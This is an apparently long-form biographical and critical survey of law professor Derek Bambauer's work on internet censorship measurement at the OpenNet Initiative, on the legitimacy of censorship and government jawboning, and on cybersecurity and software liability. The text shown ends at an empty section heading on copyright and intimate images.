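# Derek E. Bambauer: career and work in internet law, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence

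## From software engineering to censorship research at Harvard, 1996–2006

Derek E. Bambauer is an American law professor who works on internet law, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and in recent years on artificial intelligence. Bambauer worked at a software company before law school and spent the first years after it studying internet filtering, the practice of blocking websites by technical means, usually on a government's orders. Bambauer's curriculum vitae gives these posts and dates:

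- 1996–2001: Lotus Development Corporation, a software company and part of IBM, in Cambridge, Massachusetts
- 2004: J.D., Harvard Law School
- 2004–2006: research fellow, Berkman Center for Internet & Society, Harvard Law School
- 2006–2008: assistant professor, Wayne State University Law School, Detroit
- 2008–2012: assistant and then associate professor, Brooklyn Law School
- 2012–2023: associate professor and then professor, University of Arizona
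- 2023 to now: Irving Cypen Professor of Law, University of Florida

Bambauer's first teaching post was at Wayne State, though short biographies often leave it out. The University of Florida's profile *Derek Bambauer* omits it, along with his posts at Brooklyn and Arizona.

The label "software engineer" fits only the last part of Bambauer's years at Lotus. A 2018 version of Bambauer's CV lists four years as a senior user assistance writer, someone who writes help texts and manuals, then a year as principal systems engineer from 2000 to 2001. Bambauer's earlier degree from Harvard College was in history and science. Near the end of the Lotus years, Bambauer published two technical articles, including a guide to transaction logging in Lotus's server software.

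While a student at Harvard Law School, Bambauer was a researcher on the Berkman Center's Digital Media project and a student fellow of the OpenNet Initiative (ONI), a university consortium that tested which websites governments blocked and published country reports. Bambauer then spent two years as a full research fellow. According to the CV, Bambauer led a team that studied filtering laws, technology and practice around the world, analysed the test data, and led the drafting and editing of reports.

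### How the OpenNet Initiative worked

ONI began as a partnership of three university groups. According to Palfrey (2010), in *Local Nets on a Global Network*, their heads were Ronald Deibert at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, Rafal Rohozinski at Cambridge, and John Palfrey and Jonathan Zittrain at the Berkman Center. Nart Villeneuve, a technical researcher, was a regular co-author. The Berkman Center's project page, *OpenNet Initiative*, has an April 2004 announcement of the partnership, though Gill, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2014), in *Characterizing Web Censorship Worldwide*, date ONI's tracking of censorship from 2003. The Oxford Internet Institute had joined by 2007. In January 2006 the MacArthur Foundation gave Berkman and its partners $3 million to extend the research.

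The researchers started with two lists of sites for each country. The first was the same everywhere, so that they could compare countries, and covered subjects from news and human rights to gambling and pornography. The second contained sites that the government had reason to dislike or that people had reported as blocked, along with results from searching for sensitive keywords on search engines.

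ONI then had to request every address from inside the country. In early rounds it used proxy servers, computers that pass on requests from elsewhere. Volunteers who ran ONI's software on ordinary connections gave better evidence. A machine in a country without such filtering requested the same addresses for comparison. The OpenNet Initiative's *ONI Methodology, Tools, and Data FAQ*, an undated account of the later system, gives Canada as the example.

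If neither the computer inside the country nor the one outside could reach a page, the researchers treated it as dead and dropped it. If only the outside computer could reach it, they checked what the inside computer had received. A "block page", which tells the user that the content is off limits, confirmed that the page was blocked. An error code or a broken connection only suggested blocking, since networks also fail for other reasons.

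The last step was legal and political analysis. Nobody can tell from a failed request who ordered the block or under what law, so each country report set the test results beside the statutes, licensing rules and agencies that governed the network. ONI generally kept its raw results and software private to protect the testers and avoid helping censors. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that outsiders could not easily recheck the findings.

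### The China study of 2005

The OpenNet Initiative (ONI) released *Internet Filtering in China in 2004-2005* on 14 April 2005, the day Palfrey spoke about it at a hearing of a US government commission on China. Harvard's listing names six authors in alphabetical order: Bambauer, Deibert, Palfrey, Rohozinski, Villeneuve and Zittrain. Bambauer's first place therefore doesn't indicate what he contributed, and ONI credited "a large team effort".

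The method was hard to apply in China because the filters there showed no block page. A user who requested a forbidden page got a timeout or a generic error. When the team used Chinese proxies to request sites known to be open in China, such as those of state agencies, about a fifth of the requests failed anyway. A blocked request could also make harmless pages look censored. When a web address contained a banned word, the filter sent a reset, a message that cuts the connection, and then signalled that the web server could accept no more data. That condition lasted for a while, so other pages on the same server failed too.

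Two volunteers at different access points in China each tested 7,929 addresses. ONI counted a page as blocked only if both volunteers failed to reach it directly while both could reach it through a proxy outside China. Both reached 5,271 pages (66%), only one reached 699 (9%), and neither reached 1,959 (25%). As a check, the tests included 813 sites under China's .cn domain, which the state had little reason to filter because it could control them directly. Both volunteers reached 730 of these sites, and only one reached each of the other 83.

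This check is the best part of the design. One-off failures occurred at about the same rate in both groups, 9% and 10%, as ordinary network trouble would produce. Double failures affected none of the .cn sites but a quarter of the full list, so chance is a poor explanation for them. The 25% is not an estimate of how much of the web China blocked, because much of the list came from the top 100 Google results for words that the team already knew were sensitive.

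The proxy tests are less reliable. In a smaller comparison, volunteers in China confirmed 38 of the 63 blocks that the proxies had shown (60%). They confirmed 82% of the blocks on sites with sensitive content, but only 22% of those on harmless sites with suspicious-looking addresses. For example, the website of Falu, a maker of machines for producing cotton swabs, appeared through the proxies to be blocked because of the campaign against the Falun Gong spiritual movement, but volunteers in China could open it. The volunteers did confirm some cases of "overblocking", the accidental blocking of unrelated pages, but the evidence for it was much weaker than the proxy results alone suggested.

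The team tested some Falun Gong sites by both methods and could not reach any of them by either. Almost all Chinese-language pages about opposition parties, or about the Tiananmen killings under names such as "six four", were also inaccessible. Surprisingly, testers could reach 25 of 27 human rights sites on the global list, 19 of 20 "anonymizers" (services that let users get around filters), and most large American news sites.

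An appendix to the study qualifies that last finding. CNN's home page opened, but 16 of the 18 pages tested at www.cnn.com did not, and those 16 included stories on Falun Gong, human rights and dissidents.

The OpenNet Initiative also compared its results with tests from August and September 2002, a round that predates the partnership. The figures give the share of the top 100 Google results for each term that testers in China could not reach:

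| Search term | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Tibet | 64% | 38% |
| Taiwan | 47% | 14% |
| democracy China | 42% | 23% |
| equality | 24% | 3% |
| revolution | 21% | 5% |
| Falun Gong (in Chinese) | 15% | 44% |
| Tiananmen Event (in Chinese) | 8% | 48% |

Bambauer and his co-authors read this as a sign that China had learned to target its blocking more precisely. Blocking fell for vague English words and rose for the Chinese terms that mattered most to the state. In 2005, pages about "Tibet independence" were three times as likely to be inaccessible as pages about "Tibet". The interpretation is plausible, and they claimed no more than that. Google's results for these words had presumably also changed in three years, so the two rounds probably did not test the same pages.

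Other tests showed that the state's own equipment was only one layer of censorship. Chinese hackers had found a list of 987 sensitive words inside QQ, a popular messaging program, and ONI tried those words on three Chinese blog services. Two filtered 18 and 19 of the words, and the third filtered 350. Putting a dash in the middle of a word got it past the controls.

To test e-mail filtering, the team sent ten messages on sensitive subjects to accounts with five Chinese providers. The texts drew on news summaries by Human Rights in China, an advocacy group. Bambauer was then a representative to the group's technical advisory committee. No message failed at all five providers, so the team concluded that any e-mail filtering came from individual companies rather than the national network.

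According to the legal half of the study, at least a dozen Chinese bodies had some authority over internet access or content. State Council Order No. 292, issued in September 2000, banned nine broad categories of information, including anything that might "harm the dignity and interests of the State", and made service providers responsible for the content they carried. Internet cafés had to record who used which computer and keep the records for 60 days. No single statute described the filtering, and the government neither published a list of banned sites nor offered a way to appeal. Bambauer later developed these criticisms into a general theory of when censorship is legitimate.

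Cisco was one of the American companies that sold China its network equipment. It had published instructions for blocking the Code Red computer worm by matching a piece of text in web addresses. The study pointed out that anyone could replace that text with "falun" to block a religious movement instead. It showed that Cisco's routers could do this filtering, but left open whether the company had helped China do it.

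Their main conclusion was that China ran the most sophisticated filtering system in the world. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Academic Group Issues Results of Major Study on Chinese Government Internet Censorship* (2005) summarised the findings in July, and the Congressional Research Service (2005), which writes briefings for Congress, cited the study in the first footnote of a report that November.

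The OpenNet Initiative (ONI) study of China described the country's filtering as both sophisticated and extensive. In Bahrain, by contrast, ONI tested more than 6,000 sites and found eight blocked. A survey ONI published in 2007 found filtering in 25 of 41 countries, and Hogge (2007), in *The internet's fading promise*, reported that Iran and Tunisia filtered the most pervasively.

### How well the data have held up

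Later researchers have mostly examined ONI data from 2007 to 2012, after Bambauer had left Berkman, so their judgments apply more to the method than to the China study. Gill and colleagues reanalysed tests of more than 90,000 addresses in 77 countries. Four of the six authors worked at Citizen Lab, so the study is partly a self-examination, and a fairly candid one.

They found two large strengths. ONI tested from the connections that ordinary people used, while academic networks, the usual base for such measurements, blocked 26% less content on average. ONI also used lists that local experts had helped write, and in authoritarian countries, testing such locally relevant content could reveal three to five times as much blocking.

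The weaknesses came from the same reliance on volunteers and local knowledge. ONI tested around notable events, such as elections or anniversaries, and the internet providers it tested changed over time, so trends are hard to identify in the data. Its software recorded whether a page loaded but was not designed to show how a censor had blocked it. Gill and colleagues also found block pages that ONI's first analysis had missed, and they released the data they used so that others could check their findings.

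Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler (2023), in *Is remote measurement a better assessment of internet censorship than expert analysis?*, compared ONI with V-Dem, a project that asks country experts to rate governments. The two sources agreed on political filtering in about two-thirds of 74 cases, each a country in a given year. V-Dem alone reported censorship in 30% of cases, and ONI alone in 3%. Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler infer that ONI seldom accused a government wrongly but probably missed some censorship.

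Neither source can be assumed correct, so this remains an inference. It also depends on how one interprets the experts' ratings. When Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler counted a V-Dem rating of "rarely" as no censorship, the result held for political filtering but reversed for social media, where ONI was now more often the only source to report blocking. The political filtering result is also what one would expect from a method that requires proof of each block. The China team, for example, counted a page as open if it had opened even once.

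Bambauer also worked on subjects other than censorship at Berkman. In 2005 he published a law review article on unsolicited e-mail advertising, "Solving the Inbox Paradox", and co-wrote a comparison of spam laws for a meeting of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. *Content and Control*, a Berkman paper he co-wrote that year, discussed how policy choices might affect online business models for music and film. In 2006 he left for Detroit to teach contracts, copyright and trademark law.

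## Judging censorship: Wayne State, Brooklyn and the argument about government pressure

Bambauer's tests with the OpenNet Initiative (ONI) showed what governments blocked, but not which governments were wrong to do so. *Cybersieves* (Bambauer, 2009) addressed that question a year after Bambauer moved from Wayne State to Brooklyn Law School. The paper grew out of a debate with the law professor Richard Epstein in the magazine *Legal Affairs*. It proposed judging a state's filtering by how the state decides on it and carries it out, and setting aside, at least at first, what the state blocks.

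### Four tests for a filter

Earlier writers had mostly judged filtering by what it blocked. Bambauer thought this approach was unproductive, because people approve of countries that share their tastes. The United Arab Emirates blocked every site under Israel's national domain, which many Americans would resent, while Emiratis might resent American tolerance of pornography. American officials criticised search engines both for censoring political speech in China and for failing to censor copyrighted material there. Bambauer credits Peter Hammer, a Wayne State colleague, with the point that different policies on such questions can be legitimate.

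The way out came partly from medical ethics. When a health plan refuses to pay for an unproven cancer treatment, the patient and the plan may never agree about the result. Norman Daniels and James Sabin had argued that patients will more readily accept a refusal if the plan publishes its rules, gives relevant reasons and hears appeals. Bambauer asked for something similar from censors:

- Openness: does the state admit that it filters the internet, and explain why?
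- Transparency: does it say what material it blocks, and by what criteria?
- Narrowness: does it block that material and leave everything else alone?
- Accountability: can citizens influence the rules, and can people challenge a decision to block them?

China, which ONI studied in 2005, does badly. It rarely admitted to filtering and, unlike Saudi Arabia, showed its users no block page. Its officials described the forbidden material in words such as "unhealthy". Bambauer considers that vagueness deliberate, because a company that might lose its licence for carrying the wrong page will block too much to be safe. As for accountability, a court rejected the case of a dog owner who sued after a site removed his post criticising Beijing's limits on the size of pets. His was one of only two such lawsuits filed by the end of 2007.

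Narrowness is the test that needs fieldwork, and Bambauer used ONI's methods in a new way to assess it. Accidental blocking, which ONI found in China, would count against a state, but so would blocking too little. Vietnam claimed to protect young people from harmful sites, yet ONI found that it blocked no pornography and a great deal of political opposition. A filter that misses most of its stated target suggests that the official reason is a pretext. This is probably the article's most useful idea, because it lets an outsider test a government's sincerity without deciding whether pornography should be legal.

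Saudi Arabia does better than China by this method. Its regulator explained the filtering on a website, and residents could propose sites to block or unblock, although an official reported in 2001 that the censors accepted 30% of requests to block and 3% of requests to unblock. Bambauer accepts the awkward consequence that a Saudi filter against minority faiths could be open, precise and popular, and that anyone who still objected would have to dispute the kingdom's values rather than its filtering methods.

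The four tests probably do not separate process from values. Bambauer's accountability test includes a check on majorities, because "Discrimination, unfortunately, may be popular." Applying that check requires looking at whose sites the state blocks. Bambauer also bases the preference for process on widely shared norms, such as those of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A government that sees no reason to consult its citizens will not accept the accountability test as neutral.

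Bambauer wanted rival groups to turn the tests into numerical scores. Companies could use the scores to decide whether to sell filtering equipment, and governments could use them to decide whether to regulate the sales. The same year, his article "Filtering in Oz" applied the tests at length to Australia's proposed filter.

One American case in *Cybersieves* anticipated Bambauer's later work. In June 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, pressed three large internet providers to drop a wide range of newsgroups on Usenet, an old system of discussion boards, because of child pornography. No law required the providers to do this, and only 88 of the groups contained such material. The providers cut off access to the groups for customers across the country, including those outside New York, who could not vote for or against Cuomo.

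### Hard and soft censorship

Three years later, in *Orwell's Armchair*, Bambauer (2012) argued that the United States had begun to censor the internet, increasingly by indirect means. The paper starts with a blunder in February 2011, when federal agencies seized ten domain names in a child pornography case. One of the domains, mooo.com, served more than 84,000 unrelated sites. For three days, visitors to one of those sites, an IT administrator's personal blog, saw a government notice about child pornography.

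"Censorship" in the article is a neutral word. It means that a government stops a willing speaker from reaching a willing listener in advance, as opposed to punishing the speaker afterwards. Governments have five ways to do it, and Bambauer calls the first two in this list "hard" and the other three "soft":

- Direct control: the state filters a network that it runs, as Chesterfield County in Virginia did with its free public Wi-Fi.
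- Deputizing intermediaries: a law orders private companies to filter. Pennsylvania tried this, and providers cut off over a million innocent sites to reach 400 with child pornography. A federal court struck the law down in 2004.
- Pretext: officials use a law written for something else. Kentucky persuaded a trial court to order the seizure of 141 gambling domain names under a statute aimed at slot machines and similar devices.
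- Payment: the state attaches filtering to money. The University of Dayton blocked all peer-to-peer file sharing to stay eligible for federal student aid, and so also blocked updates to its students' computer games.
- Persuasion: officials ask, shame or threaten.

WikiLeaks, the site that published leaked American military documents and diplomatic cables in 2010, is the main example of persuasion. Staff of Senator Joseph Lieberman contacted Amazon, which hosted the site, and Amazon dropped it within 24 hours. PayPal stopped processing donations, citing a letter from the State Department's legal adviser, and the large card companies followed. Bambauer doubts that a court would have ordered any of this. Officials made no similar effort against the *New York Times*, which published the same cables. Because private companies formally made the decisions, WikiLeaks had little basis for a constitutional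 claim.

Bambauer then applied the 2009 tests. He thought American censorship usually does well on accountability, because elected governments carry it out and courts can review it, so he compared the soft methods on the other three tests. Pretext and payment had been fairly open, but persuasion had not, since the state's part in a private decision is easy to hide. None of the methods was transparent, because film studios, record companies or makers of filtering software often chose what to block. All three methods also tended to block both too much and too little.

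Yet the government was freest to act where its methods were least legitimate, because the courts had seriously limited only the deputizing of private companies and customers could do little. In 2010, 60% of residential broadband subscribers had just one provider offering a reasonably fast connection, and 15% had none.

As a remedy, Bambauer proposed a censorship statute. Only the US Attorney General could ask for a blocking order. The site's owner would receive notice and at least 90 days to prepare a defence, and the page would stay up until a court ruled. The government would have to prove that each page was illegal by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Providers would block only that page, not the whole domain, tell users why, and recover their costs from public funds. Orders would last at most a year.

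Bambauer called himself sceptical of censorship and did not advocate it, but he argued that if the country was going to censor, it should do so by law and in the open. He compared this with the proposal by Alan Dershowitz, who opposed torture, that judges should issue warrants for it. On the same reasoning, he called the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a bill that most internet law scholars detested, a step in the right direction, despite what he saw as serious defects. Technology Liberation Front's *Derek Bambauer on censorship* (2011) shows that he was already making the case for hard censorship in public while SOPA was on its way to Congress.

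In 2011, internet providers and entertainment companies agreed on a system of copyright warnings to users, reportedly after the Obama administration had threatened legislation. Bambauer was lead counsel for the security researcher Christopher Soghoian, who sued the Office of Management and Budget for its documents on the deal.

### What Grimmelmann and Post objected to

The law review that published *Orwell's Armchair* ran two responses. In *The Illegal Process*, Grimmelmann (2013) replied almost entirely in questions, more than 150 of them. In a post of the same title on his blog, The Laboratorium (2013), he explains the format as a play on a famous textbook of the Legal Process school, which tried to settle legal disputes by asking which institution should decide them and how.

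Grimmelmann grants that accountable censorship is better than the unaccountable kind, but a filter can be more legitimate than another without being legitimate in itself. He asks whether Winston Smith's right to read a banned book should depend only on the procedure the censor followed, and not on what is in the book. He also suspects that the ranking is close to a tautology, because openness, transparency and narrowness are roughly what people expect of any law, so censorship by statute scores well on them.

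His last question, "Does legitimate censorship legitimate censorship?", is the most damaging. A lawful route might increase the total amount of censorship, whereas Bambauer's comparison seems to treat that amount as fixed and only the method as a choice. Officials could use the statute where it suited them and keep phoning companies where it did not, and judges might become more tolerant of the calls once Congress had approved of blocking in principle.

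Bambauer had predicted the opposite, that open legislation would lead to less censorship. SOPA's collapse in January 2012 after mass protests gives this some support. Post concedes in *Orwell's Metaphors* that the bill's fate helps to prove Bambauer's point, because people could read the bill and hated it. But SOPA was only a proposal, so its defeat is little evidence of what officials would do with a statute already in force. Nothing in Bambauer's five features would have stopped Lieberman's staff from contacting Amazon, either.

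Post worried that advice on how to censor better can sound like encouragement, though he noted that Bambauer had signed a letter against SOPA's companion bill in the Senate. His main objection was the number of hearings that due process could require. The internet has hundreds of millions of sites, and if even a small fraction of the foreign owners who received a notice asked for a hearing before a neutral judge, the courts would face "an avalanche".

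Requiring proof that each page is unlawful makes this worse by increasing the number of cases. If the owners don't appear, as Bambauer expected many wouldn't, the courts can handle the cases, but only because nobody is there to argue for the site or its American readers. Bambauer recognized this problem and relied on the higher standard of proof to offset part of it, though that helps less than having a defendant would. Bambauer's CV lists both responses but no published reply to them.

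### Against jawboning

*Against Jawboning* (2015), Bambauer's next large article on the subject, does address the phone calls. Bambauer uses "jawboning" to mean threats and other informal enforcement by officials acting at the edge of their authority or beyond it. This is narrower than the everyday sense, which covers any official pressure. An official who merely criticises a company is not jawboning by Bambauer's definition.

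He sorts government pressure by how strongly it compels and how clearly the law gives the official authority over the matter. He also argues that internet companies are structurally vulnerable to such pressure. One reason, already given in *Orwell's Armchair*, is that a provider must deal with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Justice Department on many other matters and cannot risk annoying them.

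Bambauer argues that informal government pressure deserves more suspicion in areas where the Constitution limits the government more tightly. The First Amendment keeps the state from regulating most speech directly, so pressure on speech deserves the most suspicion. He extends the argument to other constitutional rights, including the right to bear arms. This is more a standard of legitimacy than a rule for courts. Only one of the article's four remedies is a set of legal limits. The others are damage to the reputations of officials who apply such pressure, more transparency, and a general readiness to call the practice illegitimate.

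*Orwell's Armchair* ended by warning against letting the government promote speech that it considers worthy, because officials will favour their own side. In "Information Libertarianism" (2017), Bambauer and Jane Bambauer, also a law professor, set out the broader theory of free speech behind this position. They argued that officials tend to overrate the harm that speech does and underrate its benefits, so courts should push them to regulate harmful conduct directly. Despite its name, the theory leaves plenty of room for regulation. It is less useful for speech that is itself the harmful conduct, such as a threat.

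### Murthy v. Missouri and the FCC

The Supreme Court took up jawboning in two cases in 2024. In one, Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users claimed that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. A federal judge in Louisiana ruled for them in July 2023, and Bambauer discussed the decision on the *Lawfare* podcast eight days later. He later wrote two pieces on jawboning for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The second, written with Enrique Armijo and published in March 2024, mentions both the case and "Our Collective Disinformation Problem" in its title.

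In June 2024 the Court ruled 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri* that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because they could not trace particular removals to particular officials. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts, had begun doing so before much of the pressure, and often used their own judgment. Bambauer had feared a similar result in 2012, when he wrote that private decisions would shield official pressure from constitutional challenge.

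In the other case, *NRA v. Vullo*, the Court instead held unanimously that the National Rifle Association could pursue its claim that New York's financial regulator had threatened insurers to make them drop it as a customer. Bambauer (2024), in *The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper*, concludes that jawboning claims under the First Amendment survived the term. He proposes that courts ask what the official threatened, what authority the official had to justify the threat, and what power the official had to carry it out.

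That standard is firmer than anything in the 2015 abstract, and it fits *Vullo* well. It would not have helped the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, who lost before the Court reached the question of what counts as coercion. They lacked proof of which removals officials had caused, and the most useful of Bambauer's 2015 remedies for that problem is transparency.

Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago also doubts that *Vullo* is enough. The abstract of her article, carried by LexBlog, describes the lower courts as deeply divided over when informal pressure violates the First Amendment. Lakier (2026) argues that *Vullo* should end the division, but that its principles will matter only if courts and other government institutions act on them.

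Bambauer has since turned to federal agencies under the second Trump administration. In May 2025 he spoke in Washington on a panel about the constitutional limits on interference in media and speech by the FCC, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, held the panel with the Competitive Enterprise Institute. The FCC is a good test of the three questions because licensing gives it great power over broadcasters, but the statute that created it forbids it to censor what they air. If its officials threaten a station's licence over a programme, they are able to carry out the threat but have very little authority to make it.

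## Cybersecurity, intellectual property and algorithms: from Brooklyn to Arizona, 2010–2023

At Brooklyn, Bambauer also began to write about computer security, starting with researchers whom software companies wanted to silence. In 2005 Mike Lynn, of the firm Internet Security Systems, found a way to run his own code on Cisco's routers, which direct much of the internet's traffic. He told Cisco, which issued a patch but would not publicise it or urge customers to install it. Lynn then prepared a talk for Black Hat, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, that would outline the flaw without showing how to exploit it. Cisco sued under intellectual property law and persuaded a federal judge to forbid the talk. It also made the organisers rip Lynn's slides out of the printed conference materials.

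### A shield for people who find flaws

In *The Hacker's Aegis*, Bambauer and Day (2011) argue that such disputes were becoming more common and that they harm the public. Oliver Day was a security researcher at Akamai, an internet infrastructure company. Intellectual property law is meant to reward people for making things, but security researchers can rarely claim any rights in the flaws they find. They look for flaws out of curiosity, conviction or a wish for reputation, and occasionally for money. The law therefore does little to encourage their work, but it lets software companies threaten them with a range of claims, including copyright, patent and trade secret claims.

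Legal scholars at the time mostly wanted the owner of a work to control information about how to improve it. Bambauer and Day consider security flaws an exception, because infringement here is hard to detect, pays well and harms third parties. A researcher who fears a lawsuit for publishing a flaw can sell it on the black market instead, so stronger rights for the software company may leave its customers less safe.

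They propose immunity from civil intellectual property claims for researchers who follow five rules:

- Tell the vendor first.
- Do not sell the flaw.
- Test on your own system.
- Do not turn the flaw into a weapon.
- Create a trail.

A trusted third party would also run a voluntary clearinghouse for information about flaws. The remaining suggestion, to make the word "hacker" less threatening or abandon it, is the weakest because legislatures can't control a word's connotations.

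The immunity would help researchers like Lynn, who had told Cisco first and meant to leave out the dangerous details. But it covers only civil claims, and officials can also threaten prosecution. In the short version of *Cybersecurity for Idiots* (2021) written for the website *Lawfare*, Bambauer describes how Missouri's education department exposed the Social Security numbers of at least 100,000 teachers. The governor threatened to prosecute the journalist who discovered the flaw. Some governments have since addressed the risk of prosecution. Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal have passed laws recognising security research, according to *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research*.

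Bambauer also represents innovators, entrepreneurs and security researchers pro bono, according to the University of Florida. His clients have included the security researcher Christopher Soghoian. In 2013 a federal court in Washington ruled in *Soghoian v. Office of Management and Budget*, the suit over the copyright-warning deal. In another case, Bambauer and the ACLU Foundation of Arizona sued the Department of Homeland Security.

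### Security as a problem of information

In *Conundrum*, also from 2011, Bambauer argued that legal writing on cybersecurity focused too much on who attackers are, what they intend and how to trace them. The internet does not reliably show who sent what, so scholars who took this approach wanted to redesign it so that it would. Bambauer thought this would badly damage free expression online and the network's capacity for innovation.

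His alternative starts from the information that people want to protect. Users need to be able to reach their data, change it and trust that it is intact. He argues that the best way to secure their ability to reach and change it is deliberate inefficiency. Legislation would lead to more copies of the data and more connections between networks than companies would pay for on their own, so that if an attack destroys one copy or cuts one line, people can use another.

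Bambauer acknowledges that measures to keep data available make it harder to keep intruders out, because every extra copy can also be stolen. His plan therefore protects much better against sabotage than against espionage.

Paul Ohm, also a law professor, praised the article in Jotwell (*The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)*), where favourable reviews are to be expected. His main reason, a good one, was that outsiders can find out how well connected a country's networks and data centres are, but cannot know how strong China's capacity for cyberattack is. A policy based on connectivity therefore depends less on secret information.

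Ohm objected that Bambauer made familiar advice look radical by calling redundancy "inefficiency", when engineers had relied on it for decades. Ohm also argued that criminal, national security and military law still have a role, as does tracing attackers. Both points seem right, but neither weakens the proposal much.

### Cybersecurity for Idiots

In *Rules, Standards, and Geeks* (2011), Bambauer argued that legal rules, which state exactly what people must do, work better for data security than standards, which require them to behave reasonably. Most writers preferred standards for technology because rules go out of date. Ten years later, Bambauer set out some possible rules for data security.

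*Cybersecurity for Idiots* (Bambauer, 2021) begins with SolarWinds, whose clients included 425 of the Fortune 500 and several federal departments. The company had used "solarwinds123" as the password for the server that distributed its software updates. Attackers, probably working for the Russian government, used its products to reach secret American systems.

In the *Lawfare* version, Bambauer states as fact that hackers guessed the password, which goes further than his evidence. The longer essay's footnotes cite a news story whose headline begins "We're Not Saying This Is How SolarWinds Was Backdoored". The password was indefensible, but it may not have caused the breach.

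Wyndham Hotels is a better example. It used weak passwords, stored guests' card details unencrypted and had no firewalls. Hackers broke in at least three times and accessed information on more than 600,000 customers.

Bambauer models his remedy on a legal doctrine called negligence per se. In an ordinary negligence case, a court must decide how careful the defendant should have been and then whether the defendant was that careful. Under negligence per se, the court treats breaking a relevant safety law as a failure of care. Bambauer wants the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to treat terrible security in the same way. They would borrow minimum requirements from more expert bodies and automatically hold liable anyone who fell below them. Obvious candidates for liability include using default passwords, leaving personal data unencrypted, and building a fixed password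 into software.

Bambauer uses the doctrine only as an analogy. Someone suing for negligence per se must still prove that the failure caused harm, but under his proposal, regulators could act before any harm occurred. He argues that most breaches go unnoticed or unreported and that a company with bad security does not bear all the losses it causes, so waiting for provable damage would give it too little reason to improve.

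The main argument for such a low bar is that the FTC has limited resources. It has roughly 1,100 employees to cover everything from antitrust to funeral homes, and it brings fewer than ten security cases a year on average. The Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces security rules for health data, can learn one industry and write detailed requirements for it. The FTC has little chance of doing that for the whole economy, especially where technology changes quickly.

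For example, Bambauer thinks the FTC should not have acted against a Georgia car dealership whose customers' data leaked through file-sharing software. An employee had taken the files home on a flash drive, and the software was on the employee's own computer. Bambauer wants generalist regulators to stick to easy questions, and it is hard to decide how far a car dealer should police its employees' home computers.

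One objection is that firms with poor but not idiotic security would escape enforcement. Bambauer reasonably replies that the FTC is badly placed to do much more, and that Congress should create more specialist regulators if it wants to fill the gap. The FTC could still bring more complicated cases, since he offers the minimum rules as a starting point.

The list of idiotic practices is harder to keep short than the title suggests. He says that no bank should be allowed to omit two-factor authentication for online accounts, but that some small organisations could reasonably do without intrusion-detection software. The minimum therefore varies with a firm's industry, resources and data, and he admits that regulators may need more rules. Early in the essay he allows that a minimum could be a standard, but later he says that the model "is built from rules, not standards". If officials first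 have to decide what a firm of a certain size can afford, they still have to make the kind of judgement he wanted to spare them.

Penalties are another weak point because, as Bambauer notes, Congress has generally denied the FTC the power to impose financial penalties in the first instance. Automatic liability is not much of a deterrent if it usually ends in a settlement in which the company promises to improve.

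He also suggests using the approach outside the FTC. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) certifies medical devices, and a smartwatch that measures blood oxygen can serve both a Covid patient and a mountain climber. Bambauer would call such products "quasi-medical devices" and hold them to minimum security rules instead of requiring full certification. This might speed up security patches, which manufacturers hesitate to issue for fear of having to certify the device again. The lighter rules look riskier for a phone that helps control an insulin pump, another of his examples, because a mistake could kill someone.

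### Safe harbours for software

In its 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, the Biden administration said it wanted Congress to make companies liable for insecure software, which gave Bambauer a chance to apply these ideas. According to his CV, he served in 2023–24 on a Software Liability Working Group at the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. During those years he wrote two essays for *Lawfare* with Melanie Teplinsky, an adjunct professor at American University who had practised technology law.

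In *Shields Up For Software*, Bambauer and Teplinsky (2023) explain why software makers rarely pay for the damage their flaws cause. Courts generally do not award damages in tort for purely financial losses, and users accept contracts that disclaim most of the makers' responsibility. A liability law would have to override those protections and define how much care is enough.

That level is called the "standard of care", and a developer who meets it would normally owe nothing, even if hackers broke in. Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024), in *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability*, set out several ways to define it. Congress could require developers to act reasonably, which suits firms of every kind but leaves them unsure what a court will decide. It could add a list of factors for courts to weigh, as copyright law does for fair use, the defence that allows some copying without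 the owner's permission.

The legal scholars Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky favour a third approach, which comes from product liability law. A court would ask whether the developer should have chosen a safer design, and a company could lose even if it had worked diligently and followed industry practice. Such trials are slow and expensive because the court must work out which other designs were feasible at the time and what they would have cost.

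Bambauer and Teplinsky want to avoid much of that expense with two fixed zones on either side of the standard. A safe harbour, or "shield", would protect developers who follow listed best practices, such as encrypting sensitive data, but only for the parts of a program that comply. An "inverse safe harbour", or "sword", would make developers automatically liable for listed worst practices, such as an administrator's account with a password that nobody can change. Courts would apply the standard of care to everything in between. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would update both lists every year.

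The sword applies the 2021 proposal in a new setting. The shield is more ambitious and needs better evidence. Experts can agree that a fixed password is indefensible without knowing what good security looks like, but officials granting immunity have to know which practices make software safer. The 2024 essay acknowledges that good data on this are lacking. If CISA chose the wrong practices, it would protect companies that sold insecure products.

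The shield could also discourage companies from doing more than the list requires. To reduce this problem, Bambauer and Teplinsky would make the list demanding and offer government money for extra precautions. The 2024 essay also warns policymakers that large companies have a reason to want costly requirements, because these keep smaller competitors out.

Older programs posed a practical problem. Most American cash machines, for example, run on programs written in COBOL, a language few programmers still know. The shield would cover older programs at once, but the sword would apply to them only after three years, about half the average life of a piece of software, with up to two more years in cases of hardship.

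Small companies and volunteer projects could have a cap on damages, except for software used mainly in critical infrastructure. At first, developers could either certify their own compliance or pay for an outside inspection. Self-certification is the weakness, since the developers with the most to hide would presumably choose it.

By September 2025, scholars and policymakers were still debating what a federal liability law should contain. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, observes that supporters of such a law had focused more on what should trigger liability than on what happens afterwards. That criticism only partly applies to Bambauer and Teplinsky, who propose a limit on damages but do not say how high it should be.

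### Copyright and intimate images

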